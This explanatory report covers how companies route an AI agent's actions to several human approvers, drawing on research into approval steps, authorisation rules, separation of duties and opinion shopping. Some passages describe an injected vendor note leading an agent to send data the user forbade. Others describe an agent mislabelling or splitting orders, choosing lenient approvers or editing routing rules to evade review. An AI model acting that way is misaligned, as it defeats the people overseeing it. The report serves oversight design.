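# One AI agent, several human overseers: conflicting approvals, gaps and accountability

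## One agent, several approvers

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over several steps and chooses at least some of those steps itself. There is no agreed definition. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote for organisations that deploy agents, instead lists common features: some independence in planning, deciding and acting towards a goal that a user has defined. Most agents that companies now adopt are built around a large language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text and produces text in response to instructions. Developers connect the model to tools, which are functions that let it search the web, change a database, send a message or make a payment. An agent can therefore order a cooling unit rather than only describe one as a chatbot would.

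Such actions cost money and some are hard to undo, so companies often require a person to approve them first. IMDA distinguishes four levels of human involvement. At the highest level, a person reviews every action. At the second, the agent needs approval at each significant step, and at the third, only at critical ones, such as a payment above a set amount. At the lowest, the agent works alone and people at most audit it afterwards. In a company of any size, one person rarely has sole authority to approve a large purchase. Finance is responsible for payments, Operations for keeping the warehouse running, and Legal for contracts.

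Suppose a company tells its agent to buy cooling units for a warehouse. The agent finds suitable units for $180,000 and asks finance, operations and legal to approve the purchase. Finance approves it only if the company pays on delivery. Operations approves it only if the units arrive within ten days. Legal approves it only under the existing supplier contract, which provides for delivery within ten days only if the company pays in advance. The agent now has three approvals, but no order can meet all their conditions. The units also give the supplier remote access to the company's network, and nobody asked any department about that.

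None of the three departments has made a mistake. The company can probably meet any two of their conditions, but it can't meet all three. It could keep the contract and pay on delivery if it waited longer, keep the contract and get the units in ten days if it paid in advance, or look for another supplier willing to deliver quickly and accept payment on delivery.

### How an approval step works

The basic cycle is simple. In the version that LangChain's *Human-in-the-Loop* sets out, the documentation of a widely used toolkit for building agents, it runs as follows:

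1. The model proposes a tool call, for example an order with the supplier, price and payment terms filled in.
2. Before the call runs, the software around the model compares it with a policy that the developers have configured.
3. If the policy requires review, the software halts the run and saves its state.
4. A person approves the call as it stands, edits it, or rejects it with feedback. Where the agent was only asking a question, the person answers it.
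5. The run resumes from the saved state.

The surrounding software makes the agent pause, so the model does not have to judge whether an action needs review. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) proposes a design for company software that agents can operate. In this design, the saved snapshot contains the tool's name, its parameters and a risk assessment. The software sends the request to whichever approver or approvers the tool's permission policy designates. While it waits, the agent can take up other tasks or plan an alternative purchase. If the request is approved, the software restarts the run where it stopped, with the same parameters, so that the agent cannot get permission for one order and place a slightly different one. If the request is rejected, the software returns the approver's reason to the agent.

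This works only if the agent cannot get around the pause. Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, point out that before agents, the person who approved a change to a company's software typically also held the credential needed to make it. An agent may hold that credential while the human reviews the change somewhere else, so the change can go through without the human's approval. Their remedy is to give the credential only to a small separate program, which checks the approval record immediately before the irreversible action. The program checks that the steps the agent actually took included the required approval, that the approver decided under the policy version now in force for the transaction, and that the item about to go out is identical to the one the approver accepted. An approval that reuses an earlier decision or comes from an automatic rule must also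 meet conditions set by the policy. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the design by reconstructing approval records from 271,035 past cases of code review, translation and writing assistance. The test shows that the design is feasible, but they did not compare it with an approval system in live use.

The requirement that the item be identical matters a good deal when several people approve the same purchase. If Legal edits the order after Finance has accepted it, Finance has approved a document that the agent will no longer send. Bindschaedler and colleagues handle edits by recording the original version, the change and the edited version. But they assume one source of decisions at each approval point and leave approvals by several parties outside their design.

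### Principals, overseers and scope

A principal is a person or body that an agent acts for and whose instructions it gives weight to. An overseer is a person with the right to approve, reject or stop some of an agent's actions, and may or may not also give it instructions. In the example, the company is the principal, and the people who answer for Finance, Operations and Legal are overseers. Each department can stop the purchase, but that alone does not make anyone a principal. One person can be both. If the head of Operations ordered the cooling units, she instructs the agent and also judges part of its work.

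The AI company Anthropic uses "principal" in nearly this sense in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how its Claude models should behave. The document distinguishes principals from people whose interests the model should consider without representing them, such as the other side in a negotiation. The supplier of the cooling units is in that position. *MPAC* (2026), a proposed protocol for coordinating agents that belong to different parties, adds that the agent is accountable to its principal, which may be a person, a team or an organisation. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes a corresponding distinction between authorisation, which ensures that an agent has a mandate from a principal, and oversight, which ensures that responsible people can follow what the agent does and intervene.

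The difference between an overseer and a principal matters when an overseer's answer contains more than a yes or a no. Suppose Finance rejects the order and adds, "Buy fans instead." Because Finance is an overseer, this is a rejection and a suggestion, whereas the same words from a principal would be a new task. If the agent bought the fans just because Finance said so, Finance would be directing a purchase it only had the right to stop.

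Disagreements are also easier to resolve when someone has authority over everyone involved. Within one company, the departments answer to a common management, so an unresolved purchase can be escalated to someone with authority over all three departments, provided the agent notices the disagreement. *MPAC* deals with the harder case, in which independent principals each have their own agent and no principal has authority over the others' agents. To settle a dispute, these principals need an agreement among themselves, a policy fixed beforehand or an arbiter they all accept.

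Rank settles some disagreements without escalation. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, treat each person an agent serves as a principal with separate aims, private information and a level of authority. In one of their examples, a chief executive tells the agent to halt development of new models, while an engineer tells it to carry on and to post progress updates on a personal blog. The agent should follow the chief executive, who outranks the engineer. But Finance and Legal each have the last word on a different question, and ranking Finance higher would not make it an authority on contracts. An overseer's scope is the questions or actions on which their verdict counts. Finance's scope covers when and how the company pays, and Legal's covers the terms the company agrees to.

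Much of the research on agents does not consider arrangements with several approvers. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) describes the usual picture as one user, a set of tools and a shared goal, even though companies already have uses for agents that negotiate with vendors on their behalf. Yang and colleagues trace the single-user assumption to training, where examples normally assign every instruction to one "user" role. The interfaces they tested also lacked separate roles for different users, so they had to put everyone's messages into one role and label each with its sender.

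### What can go wrong between the verdicts

A verdict is an overseer's answer to a request: approval, approval with conditions, or rejection. Some tools don't offer all three. LangChain and Bindschaedler and colleagues both provide for approving, editing and rejecting, and an edit is the closest option to a condition. Finance could change "payment in advance" to "payment on delivery" in the order, but the supplier has not agreed to that for a ten-day delivery. It might turn the order down, or accept it and deliver in a month, which would break Operations' condition. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026), a test of office workflows in which AI agents also play the approvers, lets them approve, reject, ask for a prior approval, ask for missing documents, report a technical failure, or reply that the request is out of scope because no rule in their field applies to it.

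Approvers' verdicts conflict when the agent cannot comply with all of them if the work goes ahead. The condition that the work goes ahead matters because dropping the purchase would violate nobody's verdict but would leave the warehouse without cooling. Some problems look like conflicts but are not, and others involve no disagreement at all.

| Trouble | Example |
|---|---|
| Apparent conflict: verdicts on different objects | Finance approves the price; Legal rejects a draft contract with a new supplier. |
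| Direct conflict: yes and no to the same act | Operations approves placing the order today; Finance rejects placing it today. |
| Conditions that cannot be met together | Payment on delivery, delivery within ten days, and the existing contract. |
| Silence | Legal has not replied when the supplier's quotation expires. |
| Gap | Nobody asked about the supplier's remote access to the network. |

In the first row, the agent can satisfy everyone by ordering at that price under the old contract. Apparent conflicts can also come from loose wording. Anthropic gives the example of a business that tells Claude to answer only in formal English, and a customer who then writes in French. The business may have cared about formality and never thought about other languages. Between departments, a more likely cause is that people have looked at different versions of the order. Recording the exact version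 each person judged would reveal this. It would also reveal the opposite error, in which three people approve three different drafts and appear to agree.

When Operations approves an action and Finance rejects it, the conflict is easy to see but harder to settle, because the two answers don't determine which should prevail. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of how agents fail and what might prevent it, treats the choice of whose interests come first as partly a governance question that technical means alone cannot decide. The company has to make that choice, preferably before the agent needs it.

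Incompatible conditions are easier to miss because every department has approved the order, each with its own condition. Software that only counted approvals would record three out of three and place the order. Comparing the conditions two at a time would not reveal the conflict either, since each pair can be met. The agent has to check all three conditions together against the terms of the supplier contract, which appear in neither Finance's verdict nor Operations'.

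A system needs a rule for what to do when an approver doesn't respond. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, warns that without a time limit an agent can stall indefinitely when reviewers are unavailable. It recommends that after the limit the software notify a second reviewer, escalate to management or fall back on a safe default, typically blocking the action. Blocking is sensible for a payment of $180,000, but it has the same effect as a rejection, even though no one has looked at the order and objected to it. AWS also recommends recording when each request was sent and when it was answered, so that a manager can tell an objection from a request no one answered.

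A gap is a part or effect of the work that falls within no overseer's scope, or that no overseer was asked about. Even if the company has a security team that would have refused the supplier's remote access, the team cannot refuse it if the agent described the order as an equipment purchase and sent it only to the three departments that deal with purchases. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of methods for limiting what agents may do, explain how permissions fall short in this way. An agent's work crosses several boundaries, and each needs its own authorisation. Someone who lets an agent read a document has not allowed it to send the document to another firm. Likewise, permission to buy the units does not include permission to open the network to the supplier.

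### What one overseer would solve, and what it would cost

Much of this trouble would go away if one person approved the whole purchase, because no second department could reject what the first had approved. That person might still set conflicting conditions but could then relax one, for instance by deciding that quick delivery is worth the risk of paying in advance. When approval is split, only managers over both departments can make that trade, because Finance controls payment terms and Operations controls the delivery date.

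With a single overseer, requests can still go unanswered, and one person's holiday can stop everything because no colleague can step in. A single overseer also does not reliably close gaps. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested people who reviewed an agent's requests alone. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor summary totals only. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file and ask permission to send it to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so a prompt that shows only the next step does not reveal that the file contains data the user did not want sent.

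Eighty volunteers each judged twelve requests, half of them unsafe, through one of four displays. They approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests with a conventional prompt, 43.3% when the display gave the exact details of the action, and 32.5% when it also included the user's original instructions and a full log of the agent's steps. With a display that linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect, they approved 24.2%, although the study was too small to establish that this last improvement was real. The typical decision took about twice as long with the fullest display as with the conventional prompt, and approvals of harmless requests fell from 91.7% to 85.8%.

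So one person with authority over everything can still approve something harmful when the request does not show the harm. The cooling units are arguably a worse case than the unsafe requests in Hossain and colleagues' study, because nobody at the company has stated any rule about remote access for this purchase. The requests in the study broke a restriction that the user had stated, so a reviewer who saw the restriction could compare the action with it. Hossain and colleagues' monitoring software returns "unknown" instead of "allowed" when its record of the earlier steps is incomplete, and in the stricter setting that they tested, it blocks the action. An order form that listed network access as "unknown" might have prompted somebody to ask about it.

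The company would also lose the specialist knowledge that led it to divide the approvals. A single overseer would have to understand cash flow, warehouse temperatures, contract terms and network security well enough to catch a mistake in any of them, on every request the agent sends. AWS warns that reviewers who must approve every action begin to do so by reflex, and IMDA considers continuous human oversight of all agent work impractical at scale. Both therefore advise companies to reserve human approval for the riskier actions. A single approver would then have fewer requests to review, but the purchases that remain are the most likely to need several kinds of knowledge.

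The other reason for dividing the work is to prevent dishonesty. A manager who alone can choose the supplier, accept the contract and release the $180,000 can also send the order to a relative's firm. Accountants have long guarded against this by assigning these steps to different people.

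## Deciding who approves what

A company can divide authority by subject, by rank, by amount or risk, and by ownership of a resource, and most companies mix these. Dividing by subject sends contracts to Legal and payments to Finance, so each question reaches people who understand it. Dividing by rank sends each decision to someone senior enough to make it. Dividing by amount might let a team leader approve purchases up to $10,000 and a director approve anything larger. AWS recommends dividing by risk, so that an agent can read data without asking, needs one reviewer for a low-risk change, and needs stricter approval to move money, delete data or write to outsiders. Stricter approval can mean several reviewers or confirmation through a separate channel, depending on the company's policy.

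An owner's say doesn't depend on the size or purpose of the purchase. Whoever runs the warehouse network decides who may connect to it. Zhou and Zhang count resource owners among those who can restrict an agent, alongside the user and the company's policies. The supplier's remote access in the cooling-unit purchase costs nothing, so a spending limit would not have caught it. A rule that the network's owner must approve every outside connection would have caught it, if somebody had noticed that the order included one.

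### One boss or two

Early management theory opposed divided authority. Henri Fayol, a French mining executive who published his principles of management in 1916, held that an employee should take orders from only one superior, a principle he called unity of command. According to HRM Guide, a management reference site, Fayol thought that dual command made subordinates hesitate and set managers against each other. The reference entry *Unity of command* adds that many later theorists disagreed.

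Many companies disagreed too. In a matrix organisation, a person reports along two lines, for example to the head of engineering and a project manager. McKinsey's *Revisiting the matrix organization* describes a Gallup survey in which 84% of US employees worked in a matrix to some extent. However, most of them served on several teams, and only 17% of employees reported to different managers.

Psychologists call incompatible demands on a worker "role conflict" and have studied its effects. Jackson and Schuler (1985), in *A Meta-analysis and Conceptual Critique of Research on Role Ambiguity*, pooled the correlations from 96 articles on role conflict and on unclear roles. On a scale from −1 to 1, and after correction for measurement error, role conflict correlated at −0.48 with job satisfaction, 0.43 with tension and 0.34 with the wish to leave. Its correlation with performance was 0.02 on objective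 measures, based on only three samples with 769 people, and −0.11 on ratings by supervisors and others. People with conflicting demands were clearly unhappier, but there is little sign that they worked much worse. Most of the studies questioned people only once, which makes it hard to tell cause from effect, and role conflict can also come from a single manager who makes incompatible demands.

In *Dual Leadership in the Matrix*, Sahlmueller, Van Quaquebeke and colleagues surveyed 111 managers who each reported to a regional leader and a business-unit leader. Managers reported less role conflict when their relationships with the two leaders were similar in quality. When a manager got on badly with one leader, a good relationship between the two leaders could partly make up for it.

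The findings about satisfaction are of little use to a company overseeing an AI agent. The last one may carry over, since two department heads who talk to each other can settle a contradiction before it reaches whoever does the work. Fayol's rule concerns only orders, so a company can maintain unity of command if one principal instructs the agent and three overseers can each stop it. Unity of command is harder to maintain once overseers attach conditions to their approvals. "Approved, if we pay on delivery" is formally a verdict, but the agent has to treat it much like an instruction.

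### Writing the routing rule down

Routing means deciding which overseers must judge an action and sending it to them. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers a precise way to state who must approve. For each action x, the company makes a list, Q(x), of one or more sets of people whose joint approval is enough. The people who have signed can authorise x if they include everyone in at least one of those sets. For example, if any two of A, B and C can approve an action, the list is {A, B}, {A, C}, {B, C}. Zhu and colleagues call this structure an authorisation hypergraph. A hypergraph is a graph whose links can join any number of points instead of just two, and here each link is one sufficient set of people.

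For the cooling units, write F for the head of Finance, D for the deputy in Finance, O for Operations, L for Legal and S for the security team that owns the network. The company might then adopt these lists:

| Action | Sufficient sets | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Compare suppliers' prices | { } | Nobody needs to approve |
| Accept contract terms | {L} | Legal must approve |
| Pay an invoice | {F}, {D} | Either person in Finance can approve |
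| Place the order | {F, O, L} | All three must approve |
| Give the supplier network access | {S} | Security must approve |

The first row contains one set with nobody in it, so the agent can go ahead with no signatures. By contrast, no group of people could ever satisfy a list with no sets at all, and Zhu and colleagues rule out such lists. A real company will also forget to put some actions in the table, so its software needs a default for them. If the default is to proceed, the agent can take any of those actions without approval.

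In this design, each signature applies to a particular action, object and version, and expires after a set time. The departments therefore have to sign a specific order, and every order the agent can draw up breaks at least one of their three conditions. The agent can collect at most two signatures, so the software places no order. Under a two-of-three rule, any order that met two of the conditions would pass, and the agent could choose which department's condition to break. The rule for combining signatures therefore matters as much as the choice of approvers.

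Zhu and colleagues also define an "authority cut", the size of the smallest sufficient set. This is how many people would have to be dishonest, or lose control of their credentials, before a false claim could get a valid approval. The cut is three for placing the order and one for paying an invoice. Adding the deputy makes payments faster but not safer. The calculation assumes that each person controls a separate credential and that honest people don't sign false claims. If one assistant holds the passwords of all three department heads, the real cut for the order is one.

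Valid signatures show that the right people approved, but what they approved may still be false. Something also has to enforce the list. When Zhu and colleagues gave four models invalid approvals, two of the models requested the protected action in more than half of the trials. A fixed check at the tool blocked every such request.

### Actions that fit two descriptions

Payment in advance concerns Legal because it is a contract term, and Finance because it determines when money leaves the company. The company can list {F}, {L}, so that either department can approve it alone, or {F, L}, so that both must agree. The first is quick, but it lets a department that cares little about the risk approve the payment. The second gives each department a veto over something the other considers its own business. Sometimes the company can instead divide the action so that Legal decides whether the contract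 permits advance payment and Finance decides whether to make one. If it can't, a manager above both has to pick a list. That manager might also name one department as responsible for the answer. Psychologists have tested whether naming one reviewer makes people check more carefully.

Other actions fall under more than one subject because of their side effects, so the company should route each action according to all its effects. If an order has two effects, joining a sufficient set for the first with a sufficient set for the second gives a sufficient set for the order. Ordering cooling units that come with remote access thus requires {F, O, L} joined with {S}, which is {F, O, L, S}. Finding out that the second effect exists is harder than combining the sets.

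That difficulty gets worse when the agent itself describes the action, because it can keep Security out of the decision by calling the order an equipment purchase. It could also split one $180,000 order into twenty $9,000 orders, each below a $10,000 limit. In both cases the agent in effect chooses who approves the order.

AWS advises companies to assign the risk level with fixed rules. A language model that processes the same untrusted material as the agent should not set the final level, because a hostile document could cause it to label a dangerous request harmless. The model may suggest a level for the rules to check. AWS also advises basing the level partly on how often similar requests arrive, which should expose the twenty small orders. Fixed rules are more likely to miss a sentence about remote access on page 30 of a contract. To catch that, the company could require somebody other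 than the agent to answer "does this product connect to our network?" and block the order until they do.

Even an agent that labels everything honestly can influence who judges it, because different plans for the same goal need different permissions. Zhou and Zhang describe a planning system, Prudentia, that uses this to cut unnecessary approval requests. Buying units without remote access to save Security the trouble is a good plan, but it may not be if the agent chooses worse units to avoid Security's questions. The two plans can look identical in a log.

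### Looking for a friendlier approver

People do this too. In accounting, opinion shopping means choosing an auditor, the outside accountant who checks a company's accounts, in the hope of a better verdict. Struggling companies most want to avoid a going-concern opinion, in which the auditor expresses substantial doubt that the company can stay in business.

Lennox (2000), in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, used data on British companies that switched auditors and companies that stayed to predict the opinion each would have received had it done the opposite. He estimated that the companies would have received unfavourable opinions more often. Early American studies had concluded that switching auditors to get a better opinion was futile, because they found no general improvement between the old auditor's last opinion and the new auditor's first. Lennox objected that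 the new auditor's opinion should be compared with the one the old auditor would have given that same year. If the old auditor would have issued a bad opinion with a probability of 90% and the new one does so with a probability of 60%, switching helps, even though most companies that switch will get another bad opinion.

Lennox (2002) used the same method in *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees* to estimate that opinion shopping motivated 17% of auditor dismissals in the United States between 1996 and 1998. Audit committees, the board members who oversee the accounts, were more likely to disapprove of these dismissals than of others. Independent members were also more likely to leave committees that disapproved.

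A company that switches auditors to get a more favourable opinion may get an honest second view from a less severe auditor, or it may get an auditor who gives in to pressure. *Auditor Switching for Opinion Shopping, and Subsequent Audit Quality and Audit Fee* (Choi, Chung and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes the two. In its American data, companies that switched in order to shop had worse audits afterwards and paid higher fees, which points to pressure. The American Accounting Association's *Opinion-shopping for auditors pays off for troubled firms* (2019) summarises the team's later study of about 3,560 distressed companies. An estimated 57% shopped, and 16% of the shoppers received going-concern opinions, against 28% of the rest. Part of that difference follows from the definition, because the researchers counted a company as shopping if it made the choice, to stay or switch, that a statistical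 model predicted would help it. Misstatements in the accounts are better evidence. They were more common among shoppers that changed auditor, but not among shoppers that stayed.

Companies can also shop for opinions inside one audit firm. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2016), in *Do Audit Clients Successfully Engage in Opinion Shopping?*, found that Chinese companies did this by influencing which partner led their audit. Chen, Francis and Hou (2017), in *Opinion Shopping through Same-Firm Audit Office Switches*, studied American companies that moved between offices of the same firm. Successful shoppers tended to have a low risk of bankruptcy, chose offices that raised few false alarms and reported better-quality earnings afterwards, so some of them seem to have been leaving an auditor who was wrong.

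None of this research involved AI agents, but the table above gives an agent the same opportunity. If it can send an invoice to F or D, and D approves more readily, an agent that has learned to get its work finished has a reason to prefer D. The company could have the software choose between them and attach any earlier rejection when a request is resubmitted. The audit evidence suggests that a record alone won't be enough, because Lennox found shopping among American companies in years when they already had to disclose auditor changes and disagreements. Congress tightened the rules in 2002 and made audit committees responsible for hiring auditors. Shopping fell sharply between 2004 and 2006 and then returned to its earlier level. Choi and colleagues suggest that a company could get round such a rule by appointing committee members who support the managers' choice. An agent could similarly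 get round the software's choice of approver if it had permission to edit the routing table.

### Sending a question to the likeliest expert

Machine-learning researchers view choosing one's judge more favourably. In learning to defer, a program decides whether to answer a question itself or pass it to a person. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick, 2022) extends this to a choice among several people. The program trains on past cases that record the true answer and what each expert said. For a new case, it estimates the probability that its own best answer is right and the probability that each expert would be right. It answers if its own probability is highest, and otherwise defers to the expert it rates most likely to be right.

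Those estimates can exceed 100% under one of the two training methods that Verma and colleagues analyse. That method divides each expert's score by one minus the sum of all the experts' scores, so if two experts each score 0.4, each appears to be right with a probability of 0.4/(1 − 0.8), or 200%. An error in one expert's score also distorts the estimates for the others. The second method estimates each expert separately, which avoids both problems in theory, though the experiments showed trade-offs.

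Experts also cost money. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) allows for this with a cost that combines a penalty for error and a fixed fee. Suppose the agent needs to know whether the existing contract covers spare parts, and a wrong answer costs $1,000:

| Who answers | Chance of being right | Expected cost of error | Fee | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program | 80% | $200 | $0 | $200 |
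| Legal | 95% | $50 | $120 | $170 |
| Finance | 90% | $100 | $50 | $150 |
| Operations | 70% | $300 | $40 | $340 |

The question goes to Legal if only accuracy counts, but to Finance if fees count too. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) covers both cases in one framework, which lets the designer set any cost for each expert.

Recent work relaxes other assumptions. *One-Stage Top-k Learning-to-Defer* (2025) sends one case to several experts at once, and *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) lets the available experts change over time. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) adds a queue and counts the delay that each new question causes for later ones. In the example, a backlog in Finance that added more than $20 in delay costs would make Legal the better choice. The program gets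 feedback on its answers only when it defers, so if it overestimates its own accuracy, it stops deferring and gets no feedback to correct the error. The paper's program therefore uses the lowest accuracy that its evidence plausibly allows, which makes it defer more often at first.

All of this depends on there being a right answer. Saketos and colleagues assume that experts always give the right answer, and Verma and colleagues measure every expert against the same true label. Verma and colleagues introduce the problem with a construction project that needs engineers, architects and lawyers, but their mathematics has all the experts answer the same question. There is a right answer to whether the contract covers spare parts, but when deciding whether to pay in advance, Finance and Operations can agree on every fact and still disagree about how much risk a faster delivery is worth. If the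 training data used management's past decisions as the right answers, the program would learn which department management usually sides with. It might then stop asking the other department, even on matters where the company had given that department the final say.

Being likely to be right also doesn't give a department the authority to approve. Finance may read contracts well enough to be the most efficient department to ask about spare parts, but that doesn't entitle it to accept contract terms on Legal's behalf. A company could sensibly use both methods, with the authorisation table setting which departments must approve and a deferral program choosing which qualified lawyer gets the file. It would have to train that program on whether past approvals turned out well, because a program trained on whether the lawyer said yes would learn to send files to the lawyers most likely to approve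 them.

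## Separation of duties

Even when each question goes to the right department, one person may answer several of them. In a small company, the head of Finance might also run the warehouse, and could then pay for a delivery that never came. Separation of duties guards against this by dividing a sensitive task into steps that different people must perform.

In *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, Li, Tripunitara and Bizri express the requirement as the smallest number of people who may together hold all the permissions that the task needs. Suppose that buying the units takes three permissions, to create the order, to approve it and to pay. If the company lets no one hold all three, the purchase takes at least two people. If no one may hold more than one, it takes three. The authority cut that Zhu and colleagues define is a similar count, but it covers the approval of a single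 action rather than a whole task.

Under dual control, unlike separation of duties, two people check or perform the same step. Banks use it for large payments, and some laws require it for particular decisions. Approval by subject also differs from separation of duties, because Finance, Operations and Legal could all approve an order that one dishonest buyer then receives, records and pays for. Writers often confuse these terms. Botha and Eloff's *Separation of duties for access control enforcement in workflow environments* gives two signatures on a cheque as the traditional example of separation of duties, although both signers perform the same step.

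### From bookkeeping to computer security

Accountants traditionally keep four jobs apart: authorising a transaction, holding the money or goods, recording the transaction, and reconciling the records with what is there. Combining any two makes some kind of theft easier. A warehouse keeper who also keeps the stock records can take a cooling unit home and record that it never arrived. If somebody else keeps the records, the missing unit shows up as a discrepancy.

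Computer scientists took up the idea in the 1970s. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder included "separation of privilege" among eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They credited R. Needham with observing in 1973 that a lock with two keys is safer than a lock with one. If different people hold the keys, no single accident, deception or betrayal is enough to open the lock. Their examples were bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only if two people both give the command.

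Clark and Wilson brought the accountants' version of separation of duties into computing in 1987. *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments* (Simon and Zurko, 1997) describes how the pair divided each business process into steps and gave each step to a different person. They also suggested choosing those people at random, so that two conspirators would end up on the same transaction only by luck. If one of the ten people who can approve an order is a dishonest buyer's accomplice, the buyer has a one-in-ten chance of getting that person. The scheme's weakness was that an administrator had to work out by hand who could do what. This was so laborious that administrators rarely repeated it, and the assignments stayed the same while the organisation changed.

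### Static, dynamic and history-based rules

Later researchers wanted rules that software could enforce without making an office unworkable. Simon and Zurko collected the versions proposed up to 1997. To see how they differ, suppose a purchase has three steps (create, approve, pay) and an employee, Ana, has just created order 17.

| Form | Rule | What Ana may do next |
|---|---|---|
| Static | Nobody may ever hold both the creator's and the approver's role. | She can't approve any order. |
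| Simple dynamic | A person may hold both roles but not use them at the same time. | She can switch roles and approve order 18. This rule alone doesn't stop her approving order 17 too. |
| Object-based | Nobody may act twice on the same object. | She can approve order 18 but can't touch order 17 again, even to correct a typing error. |
| Operational | One person's roles may not together cover every step of the task. | She can approve orders 17 and 18 but can never pay for an order. |
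| History-based | Nobody may perform every step on the same object. | She can approve order 17 and pay for order 18, but can't also pay for order 17. |

Static separation is the simplest to enforce, because the software only needs to compare two lists of names. Simon and Zurko considered it unrealistic, since people often have good reasons to hold both roles. The history-based form, which they added, is the most flexible, but it requires the software to record who did what to which order. They also let a policy fix the sequence of steps, so that approval must follow creation but either of two separate approvals can come first.

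A company may well not want Ana to approve an order she wrote, as she does in the last row of the table. It can add a narrower rule that the creator and the approver of an order must be different people. With enough such rules, it becomes hard to tell whether anyone can still get an order approved.

### When nobody is left for the next step

*Satisfiability and Resiliency in Workflow Systems* (Wang and Li, 2007) studies this difficulty as the workflow satisfiability problem. A workflow is a set of steps, some of which must come before others. The company specifies who may perform each step and restricts who may perform which combinations of steps. The workflow is satisfiable if the company can assign every step to a permitted person without breaking a constraint.

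One example is a university's procedure for submitting a grant proposal. A faculty member prepares the proposal, a clerk prepares the budget, a regulation expert and an account manager each review the result, and an account manager submits it. A different person must do each of the first four steps, but the account manager who reviews the proposal must also submit it. The clerk must come from the applicant's department, and the reviewers must have no conflict of interest with the applicant.

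A smaller case shows how such rules can block work. Three people share the purchase of the cooling units, with these permissions:

| | Create the order | Approve it | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | Yes |

The approver must differ from the creator, and the payer must differ from the approver. If Ben is away, Ana can create the order, Chloe can approve it and Ana can pay. If Chloe is away, Ben can approve it instead. But if Ana is away, only Ben can create the order, so Chloe has to approve it. Chloe is also the only person left with permission to pay, but she can't because she approved the order. Ben and Chloe therefore can't buy the units, even though they have permission for all three steps between them.

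It also matters who creates the order. If Ben creates it while all three are at work, Chloe must approve it and Ana must pay, so the purchase stalls if either of them falls ill. If Ana creates it, the other two steps can still be completed if any one person becomes absent before the approval. An agent that assigns each step to the first permitted person might choose Ben to create the order.

Wang and Li distinguish three levels of resilience to absences. A workflow has static resilience if it can still finish when up to a given number of people are missing from the start. Decremental resilience covers people who leave partway through and do not return. Dynamic resilience covers people who come and go, as long as no more than the given number are missing at once.

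Wang and Li prove that checking satisfiability is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. Their proof uses the problem of colouring a network so that linked points have different colours, with steps as the points and people as the colours. The hard cases have many more steps than people, which is unusual in an office. With five steps and 20 people, there are 3.2 million possible assignments (20 to the fifth power), few enough for a computer to try them all. With 20 steps and 20 people, there are about 10 to the 26th power, which is too many. Where the rules only require the same person or different people, Wang and Li show that a more efficient method works well if there are few steps, and later algorithms extend this to more kinds of rule. Rules about other relationships, such as "not a close relative", make the check harder, but they are still worth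 having because a married couple may satisfy a rule that demands two people without giving the company much protection.

### Checkers who miss the same errors

The usual argument for separation of duties is that requiring two people for a task makes a company safer, because two independent failures are much less likely than one. A mistake by the first person must also escape the second, and a thief must recruit an accomplice.

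The arithmetic depends on the word "independent". Suppose each of two checkers misses 10% of faulty orders. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. In general, if each misses a share p and their misses have a correlation of r, the share that both miss is:

p² + r × p × (1 − p)

With a correlation of 0.5, both checkers miss 5.5% of errors (0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9). Out of 1,000 faulty orders, 55 get through, compared with ten if their misses were independent. When the first checker misses an error, the second also misses it 55% of the time rather than 10%. At a correlation of 1, the second checker catches nothing that the first missed.

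A less accurate checker can therefore be the better addition. Someone who misses half of all errors, but independently of the first checker, would bring the combined miss rate down to 5%. For the cooling units, a warehouse worker who counts the boxes on arrival might add more than a second accountant who rereads the invoice.

In August 2020, Citibank was administering a $2 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon. According to Torys' *Revlon Erroneous Payment Decision Reversed on Appeal*, the bank meant to pass on $8 million of interest to the lenders but accidentally sent $900 million of its own money as well. One person had entered the payment, a second had checked the entry and a third had given final approval. All three wrongly believed that the settings they had chosen in the payment software would keep the larger sum inside the bank.

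The bank had separated the steps and required two checks, and nobody had colluded, but the error still got through because the three people involved shared a misunderstanding of the software. Adding a fourth person who shared it would have changed little. Someone who compared the total leaving the bank with the interest due could have seen the error without understanding the software. People may also check less carefully when they know that others are checking.

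Choate's *Federal Appeals Court Rules Citibank Entitled to Recover $500M Erroneous Payment* describes how Revlon lenders who had received about $385 million from Citibank agreed to return it, while others kept more than $500 million. Claims Journal's *Citigroup Wins Appeal Over Mistaken $500 Million Revlon Wire Transfer* (2022) names some of the ten asset managers who refused. They argued that the payment looked deliberate because it matched the debt exactly and they had no reason to expect such a mistake from a sophisticated bank with a reputation for care. A trial judge agreed with them in February 2021. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit overturned that ruling in *Citibank v. Brigade Capital Management* (2022) because Revlon's debt was not due for another three years.

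### Two officials and one bribe

Fraud raises a further problem because two dishonest people can collude. Simon and Zurko still expect separation to help, because each extra conspirator might talk, which makes a conspiracy riskier than acting alone. For much the same reason, anti-corruption organisations recommend the "four-eyes principle", which requires at least two people to handle a piece of business.

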